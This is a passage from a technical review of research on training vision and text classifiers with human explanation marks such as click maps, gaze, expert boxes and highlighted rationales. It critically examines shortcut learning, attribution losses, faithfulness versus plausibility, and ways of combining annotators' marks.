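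Giving the maps more weight in training doesn't seem to improve accuracy. *Adversarial alignment* (2023) reports results for 14 harmonized networks, including six versions of a small ConvNext with different relative weights on the two losses. As the weight setting rose from 1 to 10, accuracy stayed between 75.4% and 75.9%, and the match with people stayed between 71% and 75%. Across types of network, a better match didn't go with higher accuracy either. MaxViT was the most accurate network listed, at 78.6%, but its match was only 45%, while ViT had a match of 73% and an accuracy of 75.7%.

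Linsley and colleagues and Fel and colleagues measured accuracy on photographs from the same source as the training data, where a shortcut still works. The closest they came to testing on a different kind of image was an experiment in which Fel and colleagues hid most of each photograph. They revealed between 1% and 100% of the pixels that people had marked as important, on a scrambled background, and 199 people and the networks classified each picture as showing an animal or not. As more of the marked pixels became visible, accuracy rose in a more human-like way for the harmonized ViT than for the ordinary ViT, which used the visible parts less efficiently. This suggests that the training affected more than the gradients, but it doesn't show that the network would do better on photographs from another source.

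There is some evidence that other kinds of human data help with such shifts. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) made models' representations of images more like people's, rather than changing which regions the models use. It tested the models on six altered versions of ImageNet and described better robustness as a useful side effect. It didn't use evidence marks, so the result doesn't support click maps in particular.

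Click maps can also be used to evaluate models rather than train them. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict labels and to model what images in general look like, varying the balance between these two objectives. They didn't train on click maps, but the networks' attributions matched the maps best when training combined both objectives. Changing the training objective alone can therefore bring a model's attributions closer to people's click maps.

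### Gaze

Gaze is an attractive source of marks in radiology because radiologists have to look at every X-ray anyway. But they follow much the same routine on every chest X-ray, as described earlier. A model trained on their gaze could therefore gain accuracy just by learning roughly where the lungs and heart are, which it could also learn from a single drawing of the chest.

A shuffled-gaze control would pair each X-ray with the gaze recorded on another, to test whether a classifier benefits from gaze specific to each image. If the shuffled maps improved accuracy as much as the real ones, there would be no need to record gaze for every X-ray. The control should shuffle maps across the whole collection and also separately among healthy and sick patients, because radiologists may look longer or more widely when they find something wrong. A gaze map could then reveal the label without showing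 the evidence for it.

*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) used such a control with photographs. It fine-tuned one copy of a vision transformer on human fixations and another on the same amount of gaze data, but with fixations that no longer corresponded to the photographs. The first copy's attention matched human gaze better, so the content of the gaze data mattered for this purpose. This comparison tests whether a model can learn to imitate gaze, but not whether doing so improves its classification.

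The gain in resemblance was largest on photographs where people looked in different places (a correlation of −0.55 between gain and agreement). This may be because scattered fixations combine into a broad map, which is easier to match than one with a single sharp peak. If so, the largest gains came where the gaze gave the least specific information about the evidence.

### Synthetic faces and fake irises

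Detecting computer-generated faces is a natural test for human marks because new image generators keep appearing, so a detector has to work on fakes unlike those it was trained on. An earlier method, CYBORG, trains a detector to match maps of the regions that people found important. In *Divisive Decisions*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) describe strong gains from this kind of training in detecting new types of synthetic face, and they try to improve on it.

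CYBORG compares the human map with the class activation map for the correct answer, which shows how much each region adds to that answer's score. Piland and colleagues point out that this ignores the other answer. Suppose a patch of hair adds 5 to the score for "real" and 5 to the score for "synthetic". It will look important on the map for "real", but it has no effect on the decision, because only the difference between the scores counts. They therefore tested three other losses:

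- Difference salience subtracts the wrong answer's map from the correct answer's map and compares the result with the human map.
- Per-class salience matches the correct answer's map to the human map and the wrong answer's map to the inverse of the human map.
- Contrast salience matches the correct answer's map to the human map, and the wrong answer's map to the inverse of the correct answer's map. This gives the model more freedom to depart from what people marked.

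The face detectors were trained on 919 real and 902 synthetic faces, and tested on 100,000 real faces and 600,000 synthetic ones from six generators. For irises, Piland and colleagues trained the model on all but one of seven kinds of false or abnormal sample, such as printed photographs, textured contact lenses and the eyes of dead people, and tested it on the one left out. A third task was to detect abnormal chest X-rays, using test images sampled the same way as the training images. The scores are AUROC (another name for AUC), which for faces is how often the model rates a random synthetic face as more likely to be synthetic than a random real one.

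| AUROC, ten training runs | Synthetic faces | Irises | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| CYBORG loss | 0.602 ± 0.029 | 0.786 ± 0.091 | 0.866 ± 0.005 |
| Difference salience | 0.651 ± 0.041 | 0.770 ± 0.097 | 0.857 ± 0.005 |
| Per-class salience | 0.651 ± 0.023 | 0.752 ± 0.103 | 0.856 ± 0.003 |
| Contrast salience | 0.609 ± 0.029 | 0.790 ± 0.089 | 0.855 ± 0.002 |

Difference salience and per-class salience improved face detection by 0.049, more than chance variation between ten runs is likely to produce. Both did worse than CYBORG on the other tasks. Because contrast salience scored higher on both faces and irises, Piland and colleagues conclude that it helps generalisation, but its gains of 0.007 and 0.004 are far smaller than the variation around the averages. On the X-rays, where the test images resembled the training images, all three losses lowered the score by about 0.01.

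All four rows come from models trained on human maps, so the gain from 0.602 to 0.651 shows that one way of using the maps worked better than another, not how much the maps contribute. Measuring their contribution would require comparisons with a model trained on labels alone and one trained on meaningless maps. Piland and colleagues did train some models to match marks along the edges of the image, but used those models to inspect the explanations by eye. Their scores on the face test would have been a useful control. The best score, 0.651, is still poor for a detector, because the model ranks a real face as more suspicious than a synthetic one about a third of the time.

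### Pneumonia X-rays with a reversed shortcut

Viviano and colleagues tested whether expert marks could keep a model from relying on a misleading shortcut. They used a public collection of chest X-rays in which experts had drawn boxes around signs of pneumonia. Some X-rays were taken from the front and some from the back, which affects how the whole chest looks. In the 2,696 training images, 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one view. In the test images, 90% came from the other, so a model that had learned to use the view to identify pneumonia would tend to give the wrong answer.

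They compared ordinary training with five ways of using the boxes:

- Masked training shuffles the pixels outside the boxes, so the model never sees the background intact during training.
- ActDiff passes both the full image and its shuffled version through the network and penalises the distance between the two internal representations.
- Adversarial training adds a second network that tries to tell from the representation whether the background was shuffled. The first network learns to make this impossible.
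- GradMask penalises gradients outside the boxes, using the difference between the scores for the two answers.
- Right for the Right Reasons is the gradient penalty that Ross and colleagues introduced.

The overlap in the table is the intersection over union between the pixels inside the boxes and an equal number of pixels with the largest gradients. All figures are averages over ten runs.

| Method | AUC, reversed shortcut | Overlap, reversed shortcut | AUC, no shortcut |
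|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Masked training | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial training | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.75 |

With an AUC of 0.20, the model trained on labels alone usually ranked a healthy patient as more likely to have pneumonia than a sick one. ActDiff raised the AUC to 0.68, but its overlap with the boxes did not improve, and it fell by half or more under two other attribution methods. GradMask had the best overlap but an AUC of 0.49, which is no better than guessing. It had stopped relying on the shortcut without learning to detect pneumonia in the test images.

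When the training data had no shortcut, no method beat labels alone, and three did much worse. Masked training fell to 0.50. Healthy patients' X-rays have no boxes, so if the method shuffled those X-rays entirely, the network could separate the classes by detecting whether any part of the image was intact, without learning anything about pneumonia.

Viviano and colleagues conclude that better generalisation and better overlap with expert marks don't reliably occur together, although they did in their artificial dataset. The task there was to tell one cross from two, and the shortcut was a small box in a bottom corner, so a mask can cleanly separate the evidence from the shortcut. An X-ray's view also changes the appearance of the lungs, so that shortcut is partly inside the experts' boxes, and a model that uses only the pixels inside them can still exploit it. The colour cast that Dembinsky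 and colleagues tested in their controlled benchmark causes the same problem.

An additional experiment casts doubt on whether the boxes produced ActDiff's gain. Viviano and colleagues repeated the search for the best settings and allowed much smaller values of λ, the weight on the penalty. The selected λ was about 10⁻¹², and the AUC was 0.71, slightly higher than before. They suspect that even tiny values have a strong effect because the boxes are small, but that seems unlikely, since a penalty with so little weight should have almost no influence on training.

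Other differences between the models could explain the gain. ActDiff's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was almost 600 times lower than that of the model trained on labels alone. ActDiff also runs shuffled images through the network, which can change how the network normalises its features even if the penalty is negligible. Training ActDiff with boxes from other patients' X-rays would show whether the location of the boxes mattered.

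The results for Right for the Right Reasons are weak evidence about that method, because the search selected a setting that barely applied it. Viviano and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.0001 to 10, whereas Ross and colleagues had used 1,000 in most of their experiments. The search selected 0.0001, the smallest value, so the model unsurprisingly behaved like one trained on labels alone.

All the successes also depended on the right validation data, the images used to choose settings and decide when to stop training. In the main experiment the shortcut was reversed in these images too, so the search could select settings that happened to resist it. When Viviano and colleagues used validation images with the same shortcut as the training images, and set λ to 1, ActDiff had an AUC of 0.33 on the test, compared with 0.37 for labels alone. No method reached 0.5. This failure was not visible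 in the validation scores, as the labels-only model scored 0.92 on the validation images. Viviano and colleagues recommend choosing settings with data from a different environment, such as another hospital. That is sensible, but a developer who has such data could also train on it, and an evaluation of expert marks should include that alternative.

### A circle in place of expert marks

In a second experiment on X-rays, Viviano and colleagues trained models to detect an enlarged heart. The images came from two collections, and 90% of the sick patients in the training set came from one of them, compared with 10% in the test set. Models trained on such mixtures often rely on the patient's shoulders, so the researchers, who had no expert markings for these images, used a circular mask that excludes the edges of the picture.

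With this shortcut, labels alone gave an average AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.77 for masked training, 0.74 for GradMask and 0.73 for ActDiff. Masked training scored highest even though its gradients overlapped slightly less with the circle (0.38) than those of the labels-only model (0.40). Its results also varied the most between runs. Some of the gains over labels alone remained when the validation images had the same shortcut as the training images, unlike the gains on pneumonia. Masked training then reached 0.78 and GradMask 0.74, compared with 0.64 for labels alone.

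This supports using prior knowledge about where a shortcut is, which took almost no effort to supply, but not collecting expert marks on each image. Without the shortcut, labels alone reached 0.93, and only GradMask did better, at 0.94. A mask was therefore much less useful than training data in which both collections had equal shares of sick patients.

### Masks that a network learns

If a simple circle can help, a program might be able to supply more detailed masks too. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, propose a method called ALIGN, in which a second network, the masker, learns to mark the evidence without any human marks. For each image, it aims to make the following difference as close to 1 as possible:

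difference = probability of the correct label from the marked part − probability of the correct label from the rest

If the classifier gives "bird" a probability of 0.9 from the marked part alone and 0.2 from the rest alone, the difference is 0.7. Further penalties keep the mask small and smooth. The classifier learns to match its attributions to the mask, and training alternates between the two networks.

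Hong and colleagues trained models on one of four photograph collections and tested them on the other three. They compared ALIGN with ordinary training and several other methods, including DRE, which encourages consistent explanations without using masks. In the tests on familiar data, ALIGN without its masks has the same scores as DRE, so the difference between ALIGN and DRE should show what the masks contribute. The averages below are calculated from the accuracy they report for each pair of collections.

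| Training collection | Ordinary training | DRE (no masks) | ALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC2007 | 76.9% | 75.0% | 76.8% |
| LabelMe | 71.2% | 66.5% | 77.2% |
| Caltech101 | 44.2% | 46.2% | 46.6% |
| SUN09 | 65.9% | 69.3% | 63.0% |
| Average | 64.6% | 64.2% | 65.9% |

ALIGN was the best of the five methods in eight of the 12 pairs but did worse than ordinary training in the other four. Its average gain over ordinary training was 1.3 points, mostly from models trained on LabelMe. Hong and colleagues call the improvement consistent, which is too strong given the losses on SUN09.

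They also replaced the learned masks with two kinds that are easier to produce and tested the models on familiar data. One kind came from the Segment Anything Model, a general program for outlining objects, and the other treated brighter pixels as more relevant. Average accuracy over the four collections was 86.9% without masks, 85.7% with the outlines, 86.4% with brightness and 87.4% with the learned masks. On VOC2007, brightness did as well as the learned masks (86.90% and 86.91%). An outline that ignores the task can therefore be worse than no mask, and at least some of the gains from good masks are so small that a nearly meaningless mask can match them.

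ALIGN's results show that, for ordinary photographs, out-of-distribution accuracy can improve by a point or so without paying annotators, so an experiment on human marks should report how much more they add. The comparison did not include human marks, so it doesn't show that a learned mask is as good as one drawn by an expert.

People still have one clear advantage over a learned masker, which can pick up the same shortcuts as the classifier because it learns from the same labels. On Ross and colleagues' digit images, a masker would do very well by marking the grey square instead of the digit, and the classifier would then learn to rely on the square even more.

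## Does matching human marks change what a model relies on, or only its explanations?

Attribution losses make a model's explanations look more like human marks, but often change its decisions much less. In a controlled test from 2026, they increased the average share of the explanation that fell on the right object by up to 14 points, but raised average accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on pictures of the object alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, mainly where a mask could remove the shortcut.

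### How a model can satisfy the loss and keep the shortcut

An input gradient reflects only tiny changes in the input, so it can miss the effect of a larger one. Suppose a model tells coats from shirts by the shade of a corner patch, which is 0.1 in every picture of a coat and 0.9 in every picture of a shirt. Its score for "shirt" is −5 for shades below 0.4 and +5 for shades above 0.6, and rises steeply in between. The score is flat at 0.1 and 0.9, so the gradient there is zero and an attribution loss does not penalise the model's reliance on the patch. But changing a coat's patch from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the probability of "shirt" from 0.7% to 99.3%.

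In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) produced this failure in a small network with two inputs, one of them irrelevant. After training with a gradient penalty, small changes to the irrelevant input did not affect the network's output at any training point, but its decision boundary still curved between the points. The boundary straightened only when the researchers also strongly penalised large weights. That penalty smooths the whole model and can weaken its response to the real evidence.

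A model can also lower a penalty on raw gradients by shrinking all of them. Heo and colleagues tested this with pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a coloured decoy that revealed the answer. With the gradient penalty, the median gradient on the decoy was 0.0023, but that was about 26% of the gradient on the digit. They compared this with perturbation training, which alters the irrelevant region and still requires the correct answer. One version left a gradient of 6.7 on the decoy, but that was only about 5% of the gradient on the digit.

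The table shows average accuracy over three runs. The perturbation method here searches for the alteration that hurts the model most.

| | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Perturbation training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with a decoy | 15.1% | 72.5% | 67.6% | 96.9% |
| Diseased plants | 71.3% | 72.4% | 79.8% | 79.4% |
| Skin cancer | 77.3% | 76.4% | 78.7% | 79.6% |
| Photographs, six categories | 96.4% | 88.3% | 93.8% | 94.6% |

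The gradient penalty clearly changed the model's decisions on the digits, so attribution losses can change behaviour. On skin cancer, the penalty discouraged the model from using the coloured patches photographed next to many of the harmless lesions in that collection. Accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch rose from 55.9% to 67.1%, but accuracy on cancers fell from 79.6% to 63.2%, a drop that the average hides.

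Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, defend attribution losses by changing where the penalty applies. Their loss looks for the largest forbidden gradient in a neighbourhood around each training image:

penalty = largest value, over small changes to the irrelevant features, of the gradient on those features

In the coat example, a neighbourhood that extends 0.4 from the training shade would include part of the steep climb, so the penalty would be large, but one that extends only 0.2 would miss it. An exact search is too slow for large networks, so Ghitu and colleagues use approximations. They report about 20% fewer errors than earlier methods, and say that marks on a fifth of the training examples can be enough. This suggests that attribution losses are weak partly because they measure the gradient at a single point.

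### A benchmark with known evidence

To separate changes in behaviour from changes in explanations, Dembinsky and colleagues made pictures in which they controlled both the evidence and the shortcut. They pasted garments from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of ten kinds of clothing and accessories, onto photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten categories such as ships and dogs. The model had to name the garment. The three kinds of shortcut were a coloured patch in the upper-left corner, a category of background that tended to appear with the garment, and a colour tint over the whole picture.

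The shortcut matched the garment in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training pictures. One test set had the same match rate, while in another the shortcut was random and matched only 10% of the time. Dembinsky and colleagues trained a ResNet18 from scratch and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

They tried the four VisFIS objectives one at a time. For sufficiency, they showed the model the garment on a plain background, and for uncertainty, they hid the garment. The other two objectives, invariance and alignment, are attribution losses. Both rescale the attribution map first, so the model can't satisfy them just by shrinking all its gradients.

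When trained without human marks, ResNet18 did better as the shortcut became stronger if the test pictures kept the shortcut, and worse if they didn't, so it had learned to use the shortcut. The sufficiency objective gave the largest gains on pictures with random shortcuts, especially for patches and for backgrounds that strongly predicted the garment. The attribution losses gave smaller and less consistent gains, and the uncertainty objective rarely helped. When the training data contained no shortcut, none of the objectives made a noticeable difference. The transformer had less room to improve but showed the same general pattern.

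Even the 1.6-point gain from the attribution losses may be an overestimate. Dembinsky and colleagues tried five values of λ and reported the one with the highest accuracy on the test pictures with random shortcuts. Choosing the best of five on the test set can produce a small gain even when the marks contribute nothing. Sufficiency benefits from the same selection, but its gains were larger and appeared where one would expect a mask to help.

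Combining the four objectives didn't add their gains together. The combination helped with some patches but often lowered accuracy on pictures that kept the shortcut. Dembinsky and colleagues used the values of λ chosen for each objective alone, so tuning them jointly might have given better results.

### Behaviour and explanations on the same models

Accuracy alone doesn't show which evidence a model used, so Dembinsky and colleagues also tested the models on the garment alone and the shortcut alone:

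foreground preference = accuracy on the garment alone − accuracy on the shortcut alone

Foreground preference is a model's accuracy on pictures with only the garment minus its accuracy on pictures with only the shortcut, so a model that scores 60% and 90% has a preference of −30 points. Sufficiency training produced the most reliable shift towards the garment, again mainly for patches and strong backgrounds. Part of this shift comes from familiarity, because sufficiency training uses pictures of garments against a plain background, as does the test. The gains on complete pictures with random shortcuts are better evidence because they don't have this problem.

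The main measure of plausibility was the share of the attribution that fell on the garment. Invariance and alignment raised it most, and sufficiency raised it only modestly. The gains were clearest in three explanation methods that use gradients, including the one used in training. They were weaker and less consistent in Occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which alter parts of the picture and measure the effect on the output. One would expect this if training had changed the gradients more than the decisions. Ferreira and colleagues saw a similar gap in text, where the attribution used in the loss matched the human marks while most others hardly changed.

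The faithfulness test deletes pixels in two orders, from most to least important according to the explanation and then the reverse. If the explanation is faithful, the prediction should change quickly in the first order and slowly in the second:

faithfulness = Σ over steps i of (L_i − M_i) × ((n − i + 1) / n)³

Here n is the number of steps. L_i is 1 if the model still gives its original answer after i steps of deleting the least important pixels, and 0 otherwise. M_i is defined the same way for deleting the most important pixels. The last factor gives early steps more weight. With 20 steps, the 11th counts an eighth as much as the first.

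Faithfulness did not rise and fall with either of the other results. Invariance and alignment sometimes improved it for gradient explanations of ResNet18, but less reliably than they improved plausibility. Sufficiency often lowered it. When the background matched the garment in 95% of training pictures, sufficiency improved accuracy and foreground preference but lowered faithfulness for all six explanation methods.

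Training can make an explanation more plausible but less faithful if it changes the explanation more than it changes what the model relies on. Suppose a model bases 80% of its decision on the patch, and its explanation puts 80% of the attribution there. After training, the model bases 50% of its decision on the patch, but the explanation puts only 10% of the attribution there. Both have shifted towards the garment, but the explanation now understates the model's reliance on the patch. Dembinsky and colleagues give this interpretation of their results for the combined objective on strong patches, where accuracy, reliance and plausibility all improved but faithfulness fell.

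The drop under sufficiency may have a second cause. A model trained on incomplete pictures may keep its answer longer when pixels disappear in either order. The difference between the two orders can then shrink even if the explanation ranks the pixels well. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the explanation got worse.

High faithfulness doesn't mean the evidence is good either. If a model relies entirely on the patch, an explanation that highlights the patch can be perfectly faithful. This fits Ying and colleagues' finding that an explanation's match with human marks predicts correct answers only when the explanation is faithful.

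### Shortcuts that a mask can't remove

Sufficiency's gains were weaker and less regular for colour, probably because cutting away the background removes a corner patch but leaves the colour tint on the garment.

Attribution losses have the same gap, because a model could put all its attribution on the garment and still use only the garment's colour. These losses compared better with sufficiency on colour shortcuts than on other shortcuts, but their gains on colour shortcuts were still smaller than sufficiency's best gains on the others.

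One alternative is to edit the shortcut itself. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five ways of correcting image classifiers when data are scarce and shortcuts are strong. The most consistently effective was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which adds edited images to the training data. A program creates them by looking for a small change that would flip the model's answer. If changing only an image's tint changes the answer from "coat" to "shirt", training on the retinted copy, still labeled "coat", teaches the model that the tint doesn't matter.

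Another of the five methods finds a direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the shortcut, and penalises sensitivity to that direction. This can work for a tint as easily as for a patch, because it doesn't depend on location. It requires labels showing which images contain the shortcut, which Delzer and Bender found are often hard to get. They didn't test pixel masks, so their results don't show how much better these methods are than human marks.

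The benchmark by Dembinsky and colleagues also leaves out human error, because its marks are exact object masks that a program made from the original clothing pictures. The weak results for attribution losses therefore can't be due to annotators' mistakes or disagreements. Human marks could make every objective perform worse, and omissions might hurt the sufficiency objective most because it removes everything unmarked. The experiment had no control with random marks, so it is unclear how much of the small gains from attribution losses came from the masks.

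### When an attribution loss can work

Dembinsky and colleagues accept that attribution losses can help when the marks follow the process that connects the input to the label. They cite *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* (2025), in which Talies, Breitbarth and Melching trained a network to find the tip of a crack in an aluminium sheet. The network's input was a map of how far each point on the surface had moved under load.

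Without guidance, this type of network tended to focus on the path of the crack, where the measurements contain many errors. The area around the crack tip is a better place to look because stress rises there in a pattern known from physics. Talies and colleagues fitted the equations for this pattern to each map and used the resulting stress field as a target for the network's attributions, without anyone marking the relevant area.

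They trained the network for 30 passes through the data on labels alone, then for 370 more with an alignment loss. The controls were two misleading targets that pointed to the corners of the map, and a network without guidance. Each row below is an average over ten runs.

| Target for the attributions | Validation loss | Reliability on the most different data | Deletion score, before and after guidance |
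|---|---|---|---|
| Stress field, yes or no | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.51, 0.36 |
| Stress field, graded | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.47, 0.31 |
| One corner, yes or no | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.47, 0.59 |
| Two corners, graded | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.52, 0.55 |
| No guidance | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.60, 0.60 |

Validation loss measures errors in locating the tip, and the deletion score measures how well the prediction holds up when the highlighted areas are removed. Lower is better for both. The two stress-field targets improved accuracy on familiar data and made explanations more faithful, while the misleading targets made them less faithful. So plausibility, faithfulness and accuracy can improve together.

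The evidence for generalisation is weaker. The yes-or-no stress field did best on data from a different specimen, but the graded one did worse than no guidance, with large differences between runs. Both targets come from the same equations, so a sound physical basis wasn't enough to ensure better generalisation. Reliability is also a limited measure because it counts how often the network marks exactly one connected area, so an area in the wrong place would score as well as one on the tip.

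Another possible explanation for the lower validation loss is that the stress field gave the network a larger target area. The labels cover only 25 of more than 65,000 points in each full map, while the stress field highlights a larger area around the tip. The misleading targets don't rule this out, because they stay in the corners wherever the crack is. A plain disc centred on the tip would be a better control. If it worked as well as the stress field, the physics would have added little beyond the tip's location.

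Talies and colleagues acknowledge that tasks that suit their method are hard to find, partly because useful expert knowledge seldom comes in a form that a program can turn into targets. Human marks are meant to provide those targets. But no equation connects a person's mark to the label, so the success with stress fields gives only indirect support for training on human judgments.

Models can also be trained for faithfulness as well as plausibility. In *REFER*, Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023) trained one network to choose important words and another to classify the text. Scored relative to the other methods they compared, training for plausibility alone got 0.94 for plausibility and 0.72 for faithfulness, while training for both got 0.99 and 0.88. The two goals are therefore compatible, but the faithfulness loss used the same kind of word-removal test as the evaluation, so a model may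 learn to do well on that test without becoming equally faithful by other measures.

### The trade-off between accuracy and plausibility

If matching human marks changes a model's decisions, it may also make some of them worse. Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, measured this cost by training models with many different weights on the marks. They left attributions out of the loss. Their method gives the model only the highlighted words and trains it to score them higher for the correct class than random words from the same text:

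total loss = w₁ × ordinary loss + w₂ × loss on the highlighted words, where w₁ + w₂ = 1

The researchers trained three kinds of classifier on film reviews, tweets and hate speech from HateXplain. They measured plausibility by how well LIME's word scores recovered the human highlights. For each combination of classifier and dataset, they picked one model that seemed a good compromise and compared it with the model trained on labels alone.

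| Change in accuracy / plausibility, in points | Hate speech | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | −0.80 / +1.11 | −0.28 / +0.50 | +0.09 / +1.32 |
| BERT-Mini | −0.84 / +2.46 | +0.28 / +0.39 | +0.37 / +0.64 |
| Logistic regression | −9.35 / +6.96 | +0.56 / +0.85 | +0.24 / +0.40 |

The trade-off between accuracy and plausibility varies by model and dataset. For DistilBERT on hate speech, putting more weight on the marks at first raised plausibility with almost no loss of accuracy. Beyond a certain point, both fell because the model was learning too little from complete posts. Logistic regression on the same posts steadily lost accuracy as it gained plausibility, and the chosen model had 99.8% of the weight on the marks. On tweets, all three classifiers improved slightly on both measures.

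Resck and colleagues argue that a trade-off must exist because adding a second goal moves a model away from the best solution for the first. This is true of the loss on the training data, but accuracy on new texts can still rise if the marks keep the model from learning chance patterns in the training set, which may have happened with the tweets. The small gains are uncertain, though, because the researchers used the test results to choose the models.

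The language models' small loss of accuracy may also be specific to this set-up. Resck and colleagues trained only the final layer, so the marks couldn't change how the earlier layers processed the text. When Ferreira and colleagues forced a whole network to follow the marks, it became less accurate. A small loss of accuracy can therefore mean either that the marks fit the task well or that the model hardly changed.

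Their faithfulness results need similar care. With DistilBERT on hate speech, the explanation's words alone preserved the original prediction much better than before, by 0.25 on a probability scale. But the method had trained the model to classify short lists of highlighted words, which better prepared the model for this test. Removing the explanation's words affected the prediction slightly less than before, which suggests that the model hadn't become more dependent on them.

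### Tests that change the input

An easy first check, which Ferreira and colleagues used, is to explain the trained model with methods that the loss didn't target. Agreement between several methods is encouraging but inconclusive, because gradient-based methods can all miss the same change in the output if it happens far from the input being explained.

Editing the input tests the decision directly. For the clothing pictures, a researcher could keep the coat the same and change the patch to each of the ten colours in turn. A model that ignores the patch should give the same answer every time. If the model answers "coat" when the patch is the usual colour for coats and "shirt" when it is the usual colour for shirts, it still relies on the shortcut, whatever its explanation highlights.

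The researcher also needs to make the reverse edit, keeping the patch and replacing the coat with a shirt, because a model that always answers "coat" would pass the first test. This time the answer should change. Reich and Schultz edited the objects in visual questions this way. Passing both tests is good evidence that the model uses the garment and ignores the patch, at least on pictures like these.

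The edits used to test a model should differ from those used to train it. Heo and colleagues tested their photograph classifiers by adding noise to the relevant and irrelevant regions and comparing the effects. Higher scores meant less dependence on irrelevant regions. Training on labels alone scored 47.9, the gradient penalty 52.5, perturbation training 58.7 and the combination 65.0. Perturbation training had already exposed the model to altered irrelevant regions, so some of its lead may be specific to that kind of change. Replacing the background with another real one would be a stricter test.

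Researchers can make such edits only if they suspect a particular shortcut. Programs that search for small changes that flip a model's answer can suggest other shortcuts, including tints and textures that no mask would isolate. Other tools group similar explanations to reveal a shared shortcut, but Delzer and Bender found that the one they tested struggled when features were complex or when very few images lacked the shortcut.

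## How should disagreement and error in the marks be handled during training?

Averaging several annotators' marks keeps their disagreement in the training target, but in a 2026 comparison on hate speech it did not reliably make classifiers more accurate than training on the majority vote did. Relevant evidence that annotators leave unmarked is probably a bigger problem than disagreement, because many loss functions treat everything unmarked as irrelevant. More complete marks can reduce the damage, as can a loss function that ignores regions nobody judged. Language models supply marks cheaply, but their marks match people's much less well on long or ambiguous texts than on film reviews.

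### Combining several people's marks

Suppose three annotators mark the words that make a film review negative. All three mark "clumsy", two mark "predictable", one marks "loud" and nobody marks "film". There are three common ways to turn these marks into a target:

| Word | Annotators who marked it | Majority vote | Union | Soft weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clumsy | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| predictable | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
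| loud | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| film | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A majority vote discards the one mark on "loud" and gives it the same 0 as "film". The union keeps every word that anyone marked, so "loud" gets the same 1 as "clumsy", although two of the three people didn't mark it. Soft weights give "loud" 0.33, but that weight can mean that the word is weak evidence, that two people overlooked strong evidence, or that one person marked it by mistake, and the model is trained on the same target in all three cases.

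Averaging annotators' marks can remove a word that all of them considered evidence. For Climate-Fever, annotators gave a word 1 if it supported the claim, −1 if it contradicted the claim and 0 if it was irrelevant. Brandl and Eberle averaged these values and used cut-offs of 0.5 and −0.5. If two annotators mark a word as supporting the claim and one marks it as contradicting the claim, the average is 0.33, so the word counts as irrelevant. Voting first on whether a word is relevant, and then on its direction, would avoid this.

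### A comparison of targets for hate speech

Muscato and colleagues compared these targets on HateXplain and HateBRXplain, using two existing training methods. Supervised Rational Attention (SRA) trains a model to classify posts and to match one of its attention components to the rationale at the same time. Masked Rationale Prediction (MRP) trains the model first to predict hidden parts of the rationale and then to classify posts.

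In the table, F1 measures the plausibility of the model's attention, and comprehensiveness measures its faithfulness.

| Method and target | HateXplain: accuracy | F1 | Compre­hensiveness | HateBRXplain: accuracy | F1 | Compre­hensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRA, majority | 69.6% | 0.651 | 0.417 | 90.4% | 0.745 | 0.454 |
| SRA, union | 67.4% | 0.612 | 0.428 | 89.7% | 0.556 | 0.259 |
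| SRA, random words | 65.9% | 0.635 | 0.380 | 90.4% | 0.535 | 0.268 |
| SRA, soft | 68.4% | 0.681 | 0.406 | 90.9% | 0.655 | 0.388 |
| MRP, majority | 70.4% | 0.504 | 0.479 | 90.2% | 0.552 | 0.158 |
| MRP, union | 70.3% | 0.534 | 0.421 | 89.9% | 0.479 | 0.218 |
| MRP, soft | 69.4% | 0.373 | 0.260 | 91.8% | 0.466 | 0.190 |

(The soft rows use a loss based on KL divergence for SRA and squared error for MRP.)

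Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer targets generally do better, but these results only partly support this. On HateXplain, soft targets were slightly less accurate than majority votes with both methods, although MRP with another soft loss matched the majority vote at 70.4%. On HateBRXplain, soft targets were slightly more accurate, but with SRA the majority vote scored clearly higher on plausibility and faithfulness. It scored higher even on a plausibility measure designed for graded scores (0.831 to 0.814).

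Soft targets had a clearer advantage in predicting how annotators' labels were spread. On HateXplain, the average probability that SRA assigned to a randomly chosen annotator's label rose from 0.644 with majority targets to 0.694 with soft ones. The soft versions used both soft labels and soft rationales, so the gain may not come from the rationales. However, majority labels with union rationales reached 0.692, which suggests that changing the rationales alone can produce a similar gain.

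All these differences are uncertain because Muscato and colleagues used a single random seed. The half-point gain for soft SRA on HateBRXplain amounts to three or four of about 700 test comments. In one case, the choice of loss mattered far more than the choice of target. Soft MRP was 91.8% accurate on HateBRXplain with squared error, but 71.4% accurate with its original type of loss.

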